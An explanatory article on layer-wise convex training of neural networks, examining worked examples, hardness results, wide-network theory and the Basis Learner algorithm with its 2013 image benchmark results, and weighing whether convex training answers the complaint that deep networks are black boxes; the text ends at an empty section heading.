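# Layer-wise convex training and the claim that deep networks are black boxes

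## How networks are trained and what convexity offers

Layer-wise convex training is a family of methods for fitting neural networks. Standard training adjusts all of a network's weights together, with no general guarantee of finding the best values. Layer-wise convex methods instead divide the task into smaller convex optimisation problems, typically one per layer, for which known techniques can find the best solution. These methods also figure in a dispute about whether deep networks have to be "black boxes", systems whose outputs anyone can observe but whose workings nobody can follow or predict.

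### Layers, weights and loss

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation function, to each result. A layer therefore turns its input h into σ(Wh + b), where the matrix W holds the weights, the vector b holds the constants (the "biases") and σ is the activation function. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, leave the activation function out of the last layer, so the network's outputs are weighted sums plus constants. Training changes the weights, a term that commonly includes the biases, but not the number of layers, their width or σ, which the designer chooses.

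One of the most popular activation functions is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max{z, 0}, where z is the unit's weighted sum. The unit is "on" when z is positive, and then outputs z unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Without a non-linearity like this, adding layers would not extend what a network can represent, because a chain of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

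For watching a training method at work, though, a linear network is ideal. Take the smallest one with two layers, a single weight in each and no biases:

f(x) = w2·w1·x

Suppose the training data consist of the single pair x = 1, y = 1. The task is then to find two numbers whose product is 1. This is easy to solve by hand, but it already involves most of the difficulties that matter here. Larger networks of the same type are called deep linear networks. Shin (2020), in *Effects of Depth, Width, and Initialization*, explains that they are studied because training them is far from trivial, even though they can represent only what a single matrix can.

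A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, often as the squared difference. The training error is the average loss over the training examples, which for the two-weight network is (w1·w2 − 1)². The test error is the average loss on examples not used in training. It estimates what Petersen and Zech call the risk, the expected loss on a new example from the same source. The two errors can differ greatly. A two-weight network with zero training error computes f(x) = x, so if the true rule were y = x², its squared error at x = 3 would be 36. Theorems about optimisation, including nearly all those that matter for layer-wise training, concern the training error.

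Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the training error. The gradient lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases. The algorithm moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In practice, each step usually uses a random sample of the examples, which is why the method is called "stochastic" gradient descent. If the two-weight network starts at w1 = w2 = 0.5, the loss is 0.5625 and both entries of the gradient are −0.75. A step of size 0.1 moves both weights to 0.575 and lowers the loss to about 0.448. A step of size 2 moves both weights to 2 and raises the loss to 9. The direction was right both times, but the gradient describes the error only near the current weights, and the second step went too far.

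Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently by applying the chain rule from the output backwards. In the example, the loss changes with the output at rate 2(w1·w2 − 1). Multiplying this rate by the second layer's input, w1, gives the gradient for w2. Multiplying it by w2 instead carries it back through the second layer and gives the gradient for w1. The correct change to either weight therefore depends on the current value of the other, and in a deep network the same holds across all the layers. Adjusting all the weights together in this way is called end-to-end training.

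### Convex problems

How far can one trust such a procedure to end in a good place? The answer turns on the shape of the function it descends. Boyd and Vandenberghe (2004), in *Convex Optimization*, the standard textbook on the subject, define a convex function as one that satisfies

f(αx + βy) ≤ αf(x) + βf(y)

for all points x and y and all non-negative α and β that add up to 1. Put geometrically, the straight line between two points on the graph never dips below the graph. A bowl is convex, and so is a flat plain. A landscape with two separate valleys is not.

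Solving a convex problem means minimizing a convex function under constraints that are either linear equations or inequalities of the form g(x) ≤ 0 with g convex. The points that meet these constraints form a convex set, so the line segment between any two of them stays in the set.

In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global minimum. To see why, suppose x minimises f among nearby allowed points, but a distant allowed point y has a lower value. Every point on the segment between x and y is also allowed, and because f is convex, its value at any of these points is at most a weighted average of f(x) and f(y), which is less than f(x). Some of these points are arbitrarily close to x, so x cannot be a local minimum. A differentiable convex function also lies on or above each of its tangent planes. Where the gradient is zero, the tangent plane is level, so the function has no lower value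 anywhere. An algorithm that reaches a stationary point (a point with no first-order direction of descent) of a convex function without constraints has therefore found a global minimum.

The joint problem for the two-weight network is not convex. The loss is 0 at (w1, w2) = (1, 1) and also at (−1, −1), because the two minus signs cancel. Convexity would require the loss at their midpoint, (0, 0), to be at most 0, but it is (0 − 1)² = 1. Both perfect settings give the function f(x) = x, while their average gives the function that is zero everywhere. Networks of realistic size have many such symmetries, where different settings of the weights give the same function, and the average of two good settings may not be good.

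Without convexity, neither guarantee applies. Petersen and Zech write that a network's training error is typically not convex in the weights, so gradient descent may get stuck at a local minimum that is not global, or at a saddle point, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others. Boyd and Vandenberghe add that the result of such a local method can depend heavily on the starting point, and that the method gives little information about how far the result is from the best possible one. Some methods do find the global optimum of a non-convex problem, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

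Without convexity there is no general guarantee that ordinary training will succeed, but it often does. Petersen and Zech treat this as a puzzle and offer partial explanations, including that in very large networks most stationary points that are not global minima are saddle points. The situation is better still for deep linear networks. Shin reports from earlier work that their loss surface is not convex but has no local minima other than the global ones.

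### One layer at a time

Now hold w1 fixed at 0.5 and let only w2 vary. The loss becomes

(0.5·w2 − 1)² = 0.25·w2² − w2 + 1,

an upward-opening parabola. Its slope, 0.5·w2 − 1, is zero at w2 = 2, and there the loss is 0. One exact solution of a smaller problem, a subproblem, has done what gradient descent would need many steps to approach, and there was no step size to choose.

The parabola is the simplest case of a quadratic program, the problem of minimising

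½xᵀPx + qᵀx + r subject to Gx ≤ h and Ax = b.

Here x is the vector of unknowns, and the constraints are all linear. The problem is convex when the matrix P is positive semidefinite, meaning the quadratic has no downward curvature in any direction. Boyd and Vandenberghe use the name "quadratic program" only for this convex case. The subproblem above has P = 0.5, q = −1, r = 1 and no constraints. Least squares is also a quadratic program without constraints. It minimises ‖Ax − b‖², the sum of the squared errors of a linear prediction, and its solutions are those of the linear equations AᵀAx = Aᵀb. Fitting the last layer of a network under squared loss, with the earlier layers fixed, is a least-squares problem. Each row of A is the output of the last hidden layer for one training example, and b holds the targets.

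For convex problems, a solver can find a good answer and also show how close it is to optimal. A lecture in Stanford CME 307, an optimisation course, lists as core questions how far a given point is from the optimal value and how to prove that a point is optimal. Duality provides a way to answer both. It replaces each constraint with a weighted penalty for violating it, then minimises the loss plus the total penalty with no constraints. For any non-negative weights, the resulting minimum is at most the true optimal value, so it is a lower bound.

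Suppose, for instance, that a rule caps w2 at 1 while w1 stays at 0.5. Adding a penalty for exceeding the cap, with multiplier λ, gives the function (0.5·w2 − 1)² + λ(w2 − 1), whose minimum over w2 is λ − λ². If a solver has reached w2 = 0.9, its loss is 0.3025. Setting λ = 0.4 gives a lower bound of 0.24 on the loss, so even without knowing the optimum, we know the loss can fall by at most 0.0625. The best multiplier, λ = 0.5, raises the bound to 0.25, which equals the loss at w2 = 1, so no allowed w2 does better.

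The lower bound does not require convexity. But in a non-convex problem even the best bound may fall below the true optimum, and computing a bound can be as hard as solving the original problem. For convex problems, the best bound equals the optimum under a mild condition (it is enough that some point satisfies the inequality constraints with room to spare). Convex problems also have fast algorithms. Boyd and Vandenberghe report that interior-point methods, the standard family for constrained convex problems, almost always need between 10 and 100 iterations in practice.

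In a linear network, every layer has a convex subproblem of this kind, because the output is linear in the weights of any one layer when the others are held fixed. This no longer holds for the hidden layers once ReLUs are added. Adding one to the example gives f(x) = w2·max{w1·x, 0}. With w2 fixed at 1, the loss is (w1 − 1)² for positive w1 and 1 for all other w1. The loss is 1 at w1 = −1 and 0 at w1 = 1, but at the midpoint, w1 = 0, it is 1, which is above the average of 0.5, so the hidden layer's subproblem is not convex. It also has a plateau on which gradient descent cannot move, an instance of what Petersen and Zech call a dead neuron. The last layer's subproblem remains convex under any convex loss, because no activation function follows that layer. Any method that needs convex subproblems for the hidden layers of a ReLU network has to obtain them in some other way.

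Even when every subproblem is quadratic, solving them in turn can fail to solve the joint problem. Suppose both weights in the linear example are 0. With w1 = 0, the loss is (0·w2 − 1)² = 1 for every w2, and with w2 = 0 it is likewise 1 for every w1, so changing one weight alone cannot lower it. A solver would correctly report that w2 = 0 is a global optimum of its subproblem with a gap of zero, even though the joint problem has solutions with a loss of 0. Changing both weights together can lower the loss, which is 0.9801 at (0.1, 0.1). The origin is therefore a saddle point, and training stays there only if the layers are updated separately and the solver keeps returning 0. Since every value of w2 is optimal when w1 = 0, a solver could instead return w2 = 3. The loss would still be 1, but the other layer could then reduce it to 0 with w1 = 1/3. The usual least-squares formula returns 0 because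 it picks the tied solution that is smallest in magnitude.

Shin states the general condition for deep linear networks trained by taking a gradient step on one layer at a time. His guarantee that a step strictly lowers the error requires the layers before and after the updated layer to transmit a signal. In the example, this means w1 ≠ 0 when updating w2, and w2 ≠ 0 when updating w1. Both conditions fail at the origin.

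Gradient descent on both weights also gets stuck at that point, because the gradient there is zero. It can also approach the point from elsewhere. From (0.5, −0.5), a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.375, −0.375), and further steps shrink both weights towards the origin, although the slightest difference between their magnitudes would eventually let the algorithm escape. Solving exactly for w2 from the same starting point immediately gives w2 = 2 and a loss of 0. The example therefore does not show that either way of training is better, but it does show that every subproblem can reach its optimum without the network reaching its own.

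The case for training networks layer by layer predates the field's recent growth. In *An Algorithm for Training Polynomial Networks*, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2013) objected that ordinary training means solving non-convex problems without worst-case guarantees, and that success at it was still largely a black art. They instead built a network one layer at a time, proved that the training error decreases as the network grows, and trained the output layer by solving a convex problem. More generally, the proposal is to replace the joint training problem with a sequence of convex or quadratic subproblems, one for each layer or block of weights. Proponents hope the resulting network will be easier to understand and to certify, meaning that someone can prove a stated property of it for every input in a stated set.

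## What "black box" means, and the argument for convex layers

People who call deep networks black boxes mean several different things, and fixing one problem may not fix the others. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that their owners keep secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts consult in bail and parole decisions. She writes that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret the model if the company published it. Training methods don't affect secrecy, so the dispute about convex layers concerns networks whose weights can be inspected. Critics make four complaints about these networks.

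### Four complaints

One complaint is that nobody can guarantee what training will find. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls the missing property algorithmic transparency. For a linear model, he writes, we understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. For deep networks, we have powerful heuristics but no guarantee that they will work on a new problem. The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) adds that deep models are less transparent because they have no unique solution.

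Another complaint is that nobody can read the learned function. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree picks out the patients with high blood pressure. In a balanced tree with ten thousand such nodes, a person could trace one prediction from root to leaf in about fourteen steps, but could not take in the whole tree at once. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

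Engineers who build safety-critical systems often care less about understanding the function a network computes than about proving how the network behaves on untested inputs. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate route to trust, because one can try to verify that a network's answers are correct without tracing its internal computations. Such a proof, called a certificate, would resolve the black-box complaint even if the network remained impossible to interpret.

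The last complaint is about theory. Large networks often have more than enough weights to memorise their training data, yet they do well on new examples. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that networks generalise better than classical learning theory can guarantee or explain.

Authors do not always keep these meanings apart. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's three terms but defines algorithmic transparency as the ability to inspect the mathematical process from input to output. Any network with published weights would meet that definition, however haphazard its training. Lipton's own definition concerns the learning algorithm, so it is the one under which convex training could make a difference.

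### A transparent training run and an unreadable model

Suppose a linear model predicts the severity of a disease from 100,000 genetic measurements, with one weight for each. Its designers fit it by least squares, with a small penalty on the squared size of the weights. The objective is then strictly convex and has exactly one minimum, which a standard solver will find. Training has all the transparency Lipton asks for. But a doctor who read one weight per second would need almost 28 hours to read them all, and could not hold the model in mind afterwards.

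Interpreting individual weights would also be unreliable. Lipton points out that a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. He concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and that a compact network can be more transparent than a linear model with very many inputs.

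It is easy to prove a limit on how much the same unreadable model's prediction can change when its inputs change. If no measurement changes by more than ε, the prediction changes by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of average size 0.01, that sum is 1,000, so an error of up to 0.001 in every measurement shifts the prediction by at most 1. This limit holds for every possible patient, and proving it doesn't require interpreting any of the weights.

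A guarantee about training also doesn't ensure that the model will generalise to new data. Suppose the data cover only 1,000 patients, whose measurements are linearly independent. Then for any list of 1,000 outcomes, even one generated by coin flips, some setting of the weights fits it exactly. With a small enough penalty, the solver gets arbitrarily close to a perfect fit, and its proof of optimality is equally valid for the coin flips and the real diagnoses.

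Rudin prefers models with the reverse combination, a readable function found by solving a very hard optimisation problem. She argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. In her account, an interpretable model has a form that suits its users, and that form is often sparse. Her main example is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

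The algorithm that found this list, CORELS, minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, a further rule must lower the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Finding the best list is a discrete search, far from any convex problem, and Rudin notes that checking every list could take impractically long even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most lists, and it found the optimal one for Broward County in under a minute. The list is readable because the penalty keeps it short and its inputs are meaningful.

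### The argument in four premises

Livni and colleagues, who called training "much of a black art", supplied an early version of the case for convex layers. They also objected that no clear guidance existed on how to choose a network's architecture or size. For their own layer-by-layer algorithm, the Basis Learner, they claimed a polynomial running time and openness to theoretical analysis. These are claims about training. To get from there to a cure for the black box takes a longer argument:

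1. Standard networks are opaque because their joint training problem is non-convex.
2. Training becomes analysable if each layer is the solution of a convex subproblem.
3. Analysable training yields a function that people can understand.
4. Analysable training also yields a function that people can certify.

Premise 2 has value even if the last two premises fail. Rudin says that when an algorithm does not aim for an optimum, poor results are hard to diagnose, because either the algorithm or the choice of model may be the cause. A solver that proves its solution is optimal rules out the algorithm. The linear model with 100,000 weights is a counterexample to premise 3 as a general rule, though the premise might still be true of some particular family of networks.

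If premise 1 is wrong about why deep networks are black boxes, convexity addresses the wrong problem. As it stands, the premise cannot explain why they are hard to read. Rudin traces their opacity to their being "highly recursive": each layer computes with the results of the layer before, which is a property of the finished function. If gradient descent and a convex solver happened to arrive at the same weights, the two networks would be equally hard to read and certify, even though only one came with a proof of optimality. Convex methods may tend to arrive at different and simpler weights, but that is an empirical claim about the solutions they find, and non-convexity would no longer be the explanation. Premise 1 is most plausible as a response to the complaint about training itself.

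### How hard training is in the worst case

In the late 1980s Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that even a tiny network can be hard to train. Their network has n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one value if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and another if not. Deciding whether any weights reproduce the labels of all the training examples is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast general method for solving the problem would also give fast methods for the travelling salesman problem and every other problem with quickly checkable answers. Nobody has found such a method, and most theorists believe none exists.

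The proof turns a puzzle called set splitting into a training set. The puzzle is to divide some items into two sets so that neither set contains all the members of any listed group. For example, the items might be 1, 2 and 3, and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each item becomes a negative example with a single 1 in its own position, giving 100, 010 and 001. Each group becomes a positive example with a 1 for every member, giving 110 and 011. The origin, 000, is also a positive example.

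Each hidden unit draws a plane through the cube of possible inputs. Together, the two planes must cut off all the negative examples from the origin without cutting off a positive one. If a plane cuts off the points whose weighted sum is below −½, and these include both 100 and 010, then their sums add up to less than −1. That total is the weighted sum at 110, so the plane also cuts off 110, which is a positive example. The items behind any one plane therefore never include a whole group, so successful training solves the puzzle. Here, one plane cuts off item 2 and the other cuts off items 1 and 3. Six extra examples in three further dimensions stop the network from separating the data in some other way. A fast method for training this network perfectly would thus be a fast method for set splitting.

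The theorem is about the worst case. If no fast method for NP-complete problems exists, every training algorithm will fail or become too slow on some training sets as they grow. Medical records or photographs may not be among them, because the examples in the proof were built to encode a puzzle. Accepting some errors does not always remove the difficulty. Blum and Rivest cite an earlier result by Judd that the problem stays NP-complete for some networks even if they need to get only two-thirds of the examples right, though those networks were irregular and grew with the number of inputs. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023), which also proves hardness results, says that an approximate optimum is arguably often enough in practice.

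The theorem also takes the network as given, and Blum and Rivest found that using a different network can remove the difficulty. Training is also NP-complete for a version of their network whose output unit fires when exactly one hidden unit fires, if inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit can classify any data that this version can if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. Linear programming, a convex method, then finds the weights in polynomial time. Convex layers also rely on replacing the model with a larger one that is easy to fit.

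Modern networks mostly use units other than thresholds, but training ReLUs is also hard in the worst case. According to *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018), finding the weights that minimise squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU, and so is getting close to the minimum. This is a problem for premise 1, which attributes the difficulty to training the layers jointly. A single unit is hard to train even though it has no layers to train jointly, so dividing a network into layers does not by itself produce easy subproblems.

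If weights can be any real numbers, training even simple networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which theorists believe to be harder than any problem in NP. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) instead restricts the weights to finite strings of bits, as real computers do. Training deep ReLU networks is then NP-complete. Training deep networks whose activation function is a polynomial of degree two or more is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. Under standard conjectures, even computing the sign of one gradient entry is intractable for these polynomial networks. The Basis Learner can still build networks of closely related quadratic units in polynomial time, because it may add units until the examples fit, whereas the hardness theorem applies to an architecture fixed in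 advance.

Boche and colleagues prove that, with real-valued weights, no single algorithm can recover every network exactly from samples of its behaviour, however long it runs. This limit also depends on the setting. It disappears when numbers are quantised, and it can be avoided by accepting less than exact recovery.

Practitioners mostly ignore the hardness results. O'Reilly's *The hard thing about deep learning* describes the usual policy as running gradient descent for as long as time allows, which gives good enough minima for image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Doron-Arad and Mossel warn against reading their theorems as claims about typical training runs. But success in practice does not guarantee that the next run will succeed, so Lipton's complaint about training still applies.

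### Proofs for very wide networks

Since 2018, theorists have obtained such guarantees for one class of networks without making the joint problem convex. They showed that gradient descent on all the weights reaches a global optimum if the hidden layers are wide enough. The proofs start from a linear approximation around the random initial weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here θ stands for all the network's weights and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to them. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of the input x, but it is linear in θ. Fitting it under squared loss is therefore a linear least-squares problem, which is convex.

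Why should the approximation stay accurate while training changes the weights? A linear network with m hidden units shows the reason:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₘuₘ)·x/√m.

Suppose every weight starts at 1 or −1 at random, and the output at x = 1 has to rise by 1. The gradient for each of the 2m weights is 1/√m in size, so to first order it is enough to move each weight by 1/(2√m). With one hidden unit, that is 0.5, half the weight's initial size. With 10,000 hidden units, it is only 0.005, because 20,000 weights share the change, and the linear approximation of the output is off by at most 0.0025.

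The theory summarises training with the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀),

which measures how strongly a small gradient step on one example changes the output on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the proofs as a bootstrap. One first assumes that the kernel stays almost constant. Training then behaves like least squares, and one can show that the weights travel only a short distance. In a wide enough network, a distance that short barely alters the kernel, which justifies the assumption. The proofs also need the features to be linearly independent across the training examples, so that some setting of the weights fits every label.

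This counts against premise 1 in its strict form, since training has a guarantee even though the joint problem is still non-convex. Defenders of the premise can fairly reply that the proofs work by showing that training is almost convex along the path it takes, which confirms that convexity is what makes training analysable. Neither argument makes the network easier to read. In this regime, a network with a million weights is in effect a linear model with a million features, each the derivative of a random network with respect to one weight. It is harder to read than the genetic model, whose inputs had names.

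A drawback of the guarantee is that the network keeps the features it had at random initialisation, because the weights hardly move and so the outputs of the hidden layers hardly change. Theorists call this lazy training and contrast it with a "rich" regime, in which hidden units adapt to the data. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a network of 200 ReLUs learns to imitate one with only three. The two runs they show differ only in the number that multiplies the network's output. When it is 0.1, the hidden units' weights grow and cluster around the directions of the three target units, so the network finds the structure of the task. When it is 30, the loss still falls, but the weights hardly move and the network does not find that structure. According to Simon and colleagues, the lazy approximation also tends to overestimate how much data a real network needs, because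 it leaves out how hidden units adapt to the data.

Two papers from 2025 soften the contrast. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that in ReLU networks of finite width, even those with far more weights than they need, the last hidden layer moves significantly from its initial state. It argues that the division into lazy and feature-learning regimes may be too simple. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a network can both reach a global optimum and learn features under μP, a particular way of scaling the initial weights and step sizes with width. So a convergence guarantee does not require frozen features. However, the proof is for infinitely wide networks, and it does not establish how much of the result carries over to networks of ordinary size.

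### Where the theory stands

Simon and colleagues, a group of fourteen theorists, are optimistic about the theory of deep learning but call the present understanding "primitive". Engineers find most training methods by trial and error, and theory plays a small part in daily practice. But the test loss of large networks falls as a power law in computation, data and network size, regularly enough to extrapolate, although nobody can yet derive the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic cases. With μP, engineers can also tune the learning rate on a small model and use nearly the same value on a large one. The emerging theory focuses on accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than worst-case bounds, so it does not offer the kind of guarantee that proponents of convex layers want. On generalisation, Simon and colleagues think it likely that training favours simple functions,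 but nobody has yet worked out how it does so in real networks.

Their diagnosis also differs from premise 1, because they see the central obstacle as complexity rather than opacity. Researchers choose the architecture, the data and the learning rule, and they can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. But they cannot work out how these things interact, because the dynamics are non-linear, coupled and high-dimensional, and the data have resisted simple description. Convex subproblems could simplify the dynamics, but they would not make the data easier to describe.

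In their view, even a complete theory of training would leave the learned function largely unexplained, because it would be too low-level to show what a network's internal features mean. They expect that explanation to come from mechanistic interpretability, which takes trained networks apart to find the mechanisms behind their behaviour. They describe this field as still largely a qualitative science.

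## Growing a network layer by layer

Greedy layer-wise training builds one layer, freezes it, and builds the next on top. Later steps can't fix a bad layer, so a greedy method needs some assurance that each new layer helps. Livni and colleagues used linear algebra to provide this assurance for an unusual kind of network. BoostResNet, a later method, provides it for a standard architecture, but only under an assumption about how much each new layer improves on the last.

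### The Basis Learner

A function affects the training error only through its values on the training examples. With m examples, these values form a vector of m numbers, as do the labels. For example, the function that always outputs 1 has the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Polynomials can take any values at m distinct points, so there are m polynomials whose vectors form a basis, meaning that every list of m labels is a weighted sum of those vectors. If a network's hidden units compute such polynomials, a linear output layer can fit any labels.

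The difficulty is finding these polynomials cheaply. A general polynomial of degree 4 in the 784 pixels of a small image has about 16 billion coefficients. Livni and colleagues never write them out. Their algorithm, the Basis Learner, reaches higher degrees by multiplying units that the network already has:

1. Build the first layer. Put the training inputs in a matrix with one row per example, add a column of ones, and find linearly independent combinations of the columns that span the same space. There are at most d + 1 of them for d inputs. Each is a linear function of the input and becomes a unit.
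2. List the candidates for the next layer. Multiply every unit of the newest layer by every unit of the first layer.
3. Select among the candidates. Take them one at a time and subtract from each candidate's vector its projection onto the span of the units kept so far. If something is left over, keep the candidate as a new unit. If nothing is left, drop it, because a weighted sum of existing units already reproduces it on the training data.
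4. Fit the output layer to the units of all layers by minimising a convex loss. If the error on held-out examples is low enough, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

The candidates in step 2 are sufficient because any polynomial of degree t is a lower-degree polynomial plus a sum of products, each of a linear function and a polynomial of degree t − 1. Products with the older layers are unnecessary because earlier rounds have already covered them.

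XOR, the classic problem that no linear model can solve, illustrates the steps. The inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the label is 1 if the two coordinates agree and −1 if they differ. On these points, the linear functions 1, x1 and x2 have the vectors (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), while the labels have the vector (1, −1, −1, 1). The label vector is at right angles to the other three, so least squares gives each of them a weight of 0. The network therefore outputs 0 everywhere, with a mean squared error of 1. Multiplying the three units by one another and by themselves yields six products. Five repeat old vectors, since x1² and x2² both equal 1 on these points. The sixth, x1·x2, matches the label vector. The algorithm keeps it, the output layer gives it a weight of 1, and the error falls to 0.

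In this version of the algorithm, step 4 is the first step to use the labels and the only one to solve an optimisation problem. The algorithm chooses the hidden layers using linear algebra, so convexity matters only for the output. This contradicts premise 2 of the argument for convex layers, according to which the hidden layers are solutions of convex subproblems.

### What the theorem guarantees

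For m distinct examples with d inputs each, where d is at most m, Livni and colleagues prove that the finished network has at most m + 1 units, counting the output. Building it takes on the order of dm⁴ steps, plus the time to fit the output layer. Adding a layer never raises the training error, and the error reaches zero after at most m rounds, provided the loss can reach zero. The XOR network has the maximum of five units for its four examples, with three linear units, one product and one output.

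Adding a layer never raises the error, and the proof is short. Let F be the matrix whose columns are the units' vectors. The output layer can produce any prediction of the form Fw, where w is a list of weights. A new layer adds columns to F without changing the old ones, so every earlier prediction can still be produced by giving the new units zero weight. Since the new set of possible predictions contains the old one, its minimum error cannot be higher. The argument assumes that the solver finds the minimum each time, which it can do because the output problem is convex.

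The training error never rises when a layer is added, but it can stay the same before falling at a later layer. Suppose the data are the eight points whose three coordinates are each 1 or −1, and the label is the product x1·x2·x3. The values of any polynomial of degree 2 or less on these points form a vector orthogonal to the labels, so the mean squared error is 1 after the first layer and still 1 after the second, which adds the three pairwise products. The third layer adds x1·x2·x3 and brings the error to 0, so stopping because the second layer didn't reduce the error would end training one layer too early.

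The algorithm runs out of new units only when the error is at its minimum. If a round produces no new unit, then the existing units, which span all polynomials of degree t − 1 on the data, also span those of degree t. By the same rule about products, they span those of degree t + 1, and so on for every degree. Since polynomials can take any values on distinct points, the units already span every list of labels, so the error is already at its minimum.

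### Limiting the width

The idealised algorithm is too slow for large datasets. With 10,000 images of 784 pixels, dm⁴ is about 8 × 10¹⁸, and doubling the number of images multiplies it by 16. A layer may also need nearly as many units as there are examples, which increases the risk of overfitting. Livni and colleagues therefore add a practical variant that caps the width of each layer at γ. The first layer keeps only the γ directions in which the data vary most, much as principal component analysis does. Each later layer takes up to γ candidates, this time using the labels to choose them. The algorithm subtracts whatever the existing units explain from both the candidates and the labels, then picks the candidates whose remainders correlate best with the remainder of the labels. For a fixed width and depth, the running time grows linearly with the number of examples.

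The error still never rises, by the same argument about nested sets, but the capped algorithm can stop at an error above zero. On the XOR points the functions 1, x1 and x2 are equally large, so a cap of 2 might keep only 1 and x1. Their products are 1 and x1 again, so no candidate adds a new function, and training ends with an error of 1.

To rule this out, the variant's theorem requires the outputs of the first layer to be in "general position", meaning that for any m different monomials (products of powers of those outputs), the vectors of their values on the m examples are linearly independent. This makes every new product useful until there are m units. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Data with coordinates of 1 and −1 violate it because the monomials x1² and 1 have the same values, but a cap of 3 is still enough to solve XOR. Livni and colleagues expect the condition to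 hold on natural data, and training never got stuck in their experiments.

The three-coordinate example also shows a weakness in the label-guided choice. When the algorithm picks its second layer, every candidate has a correlation of exactly zero with the labels, so the rule can't rank them. This does little harm with three inputs, because any product of two of them leads to the right answer in the next layer. But if the label were the product of twenty out of a thousand inputs, the algorithm would have to build many layers of a narrow network without guidance from the labels.

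### Results on eight image datasets

Livni and colleagues tested the capped version on eight benchmarks of 28 × 28 pixel images, which other researchers designed in 2007 to be hard for shallow models. Most have 12,000 training images, and all have 50,000 test images. Five are variants of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In two others, one with photographs in the picture and one without, the task is to tell whether a rectangle is taller than it is wide. In the last, it is to tell whether a shape is convex. For each dataset, the team tuned only the width, the depth and the strength of a penalty on large output weights.

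The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified. The figures for the other methods come from the 2007 study. The ordinary neural network has one hidden layer. The support vector machine (SVM) is a convex method that fits a linear model to a large fixed set of features. DBN-3 is a deep belief network with three hidden layers. Its layers are also trained one at a time, then adjusted together.

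| Dataset | Neural network | SVM (RBF kernel) | DBN-3 | Basis Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4.69 | 3.03 | 3.11 | 3.56 |
| Rotated digits | 18.11 | 11.11 | 10.30 | 10.30 |
| Digits on image backgrounds | 27.41 | 22.61 | 16.31 | 22.43 |
| Digits on random noise | 20.04 | 14.58 | 6.73 | 9.17 |
| Rotated digits on images | 62.16 | 55.18 | 47.39 | 50.47 |
| Rectangles | 7.16 | 2.15 | 2.60 | 4.75 |
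| Rectangles with images | 33.20 | 24.04 | 22.50 | 22.92 |
| Convex shapes | 32.25 | 19.13 | 18.63 | 15.45 |

The Basis Learner beat the ordinary network on all eight datasets and the SVM on six. It beat DBN-3 on one dataset, tied on one and lost on six, with a wide loss on digits with image backgrounds. The plain-digit result makes the method look slightly better than it should, because Livni and colleagues tried four extra architectures for that dataset. Without them the error was 4.32%. They call the results preliminary, and by the standards of 2013 the results were respectable for a method with three settings to tune. The comparison is little guide to how the method would do against today's networks.

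The theorem concerns training error and does not guarantee a low test error. On the rectangles dataset, which has only 1,200 training images, the training error was zero even after tuning the penalty, but the test error was higher than that of every rival except the ordinary network. On rotated digits, Livni and colleagues plotted the error against the size of the network. A network of depth 2, which is a linear classifier, had an error of around 50% on both training and held-out images. As the network grew, the lowest attainable training error fell to almost zero, in line with the theorem, while the error on held-out images fell at first and then rose. The held-out data therefore determine when to stop growing the network.

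The sparse wiring also mattered. Each hidden unit after the first layer multiplies the outputs of just two others. When the team inserted a full matrix of weights between layers, so that each new layer formed an orthogonal basis, the networks tended to overfit and perform worse. Both designs span the same functions on the training data when the width is unlimited, so the proof about training error does not explain the difference in performance.

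### Boosting residual blocks

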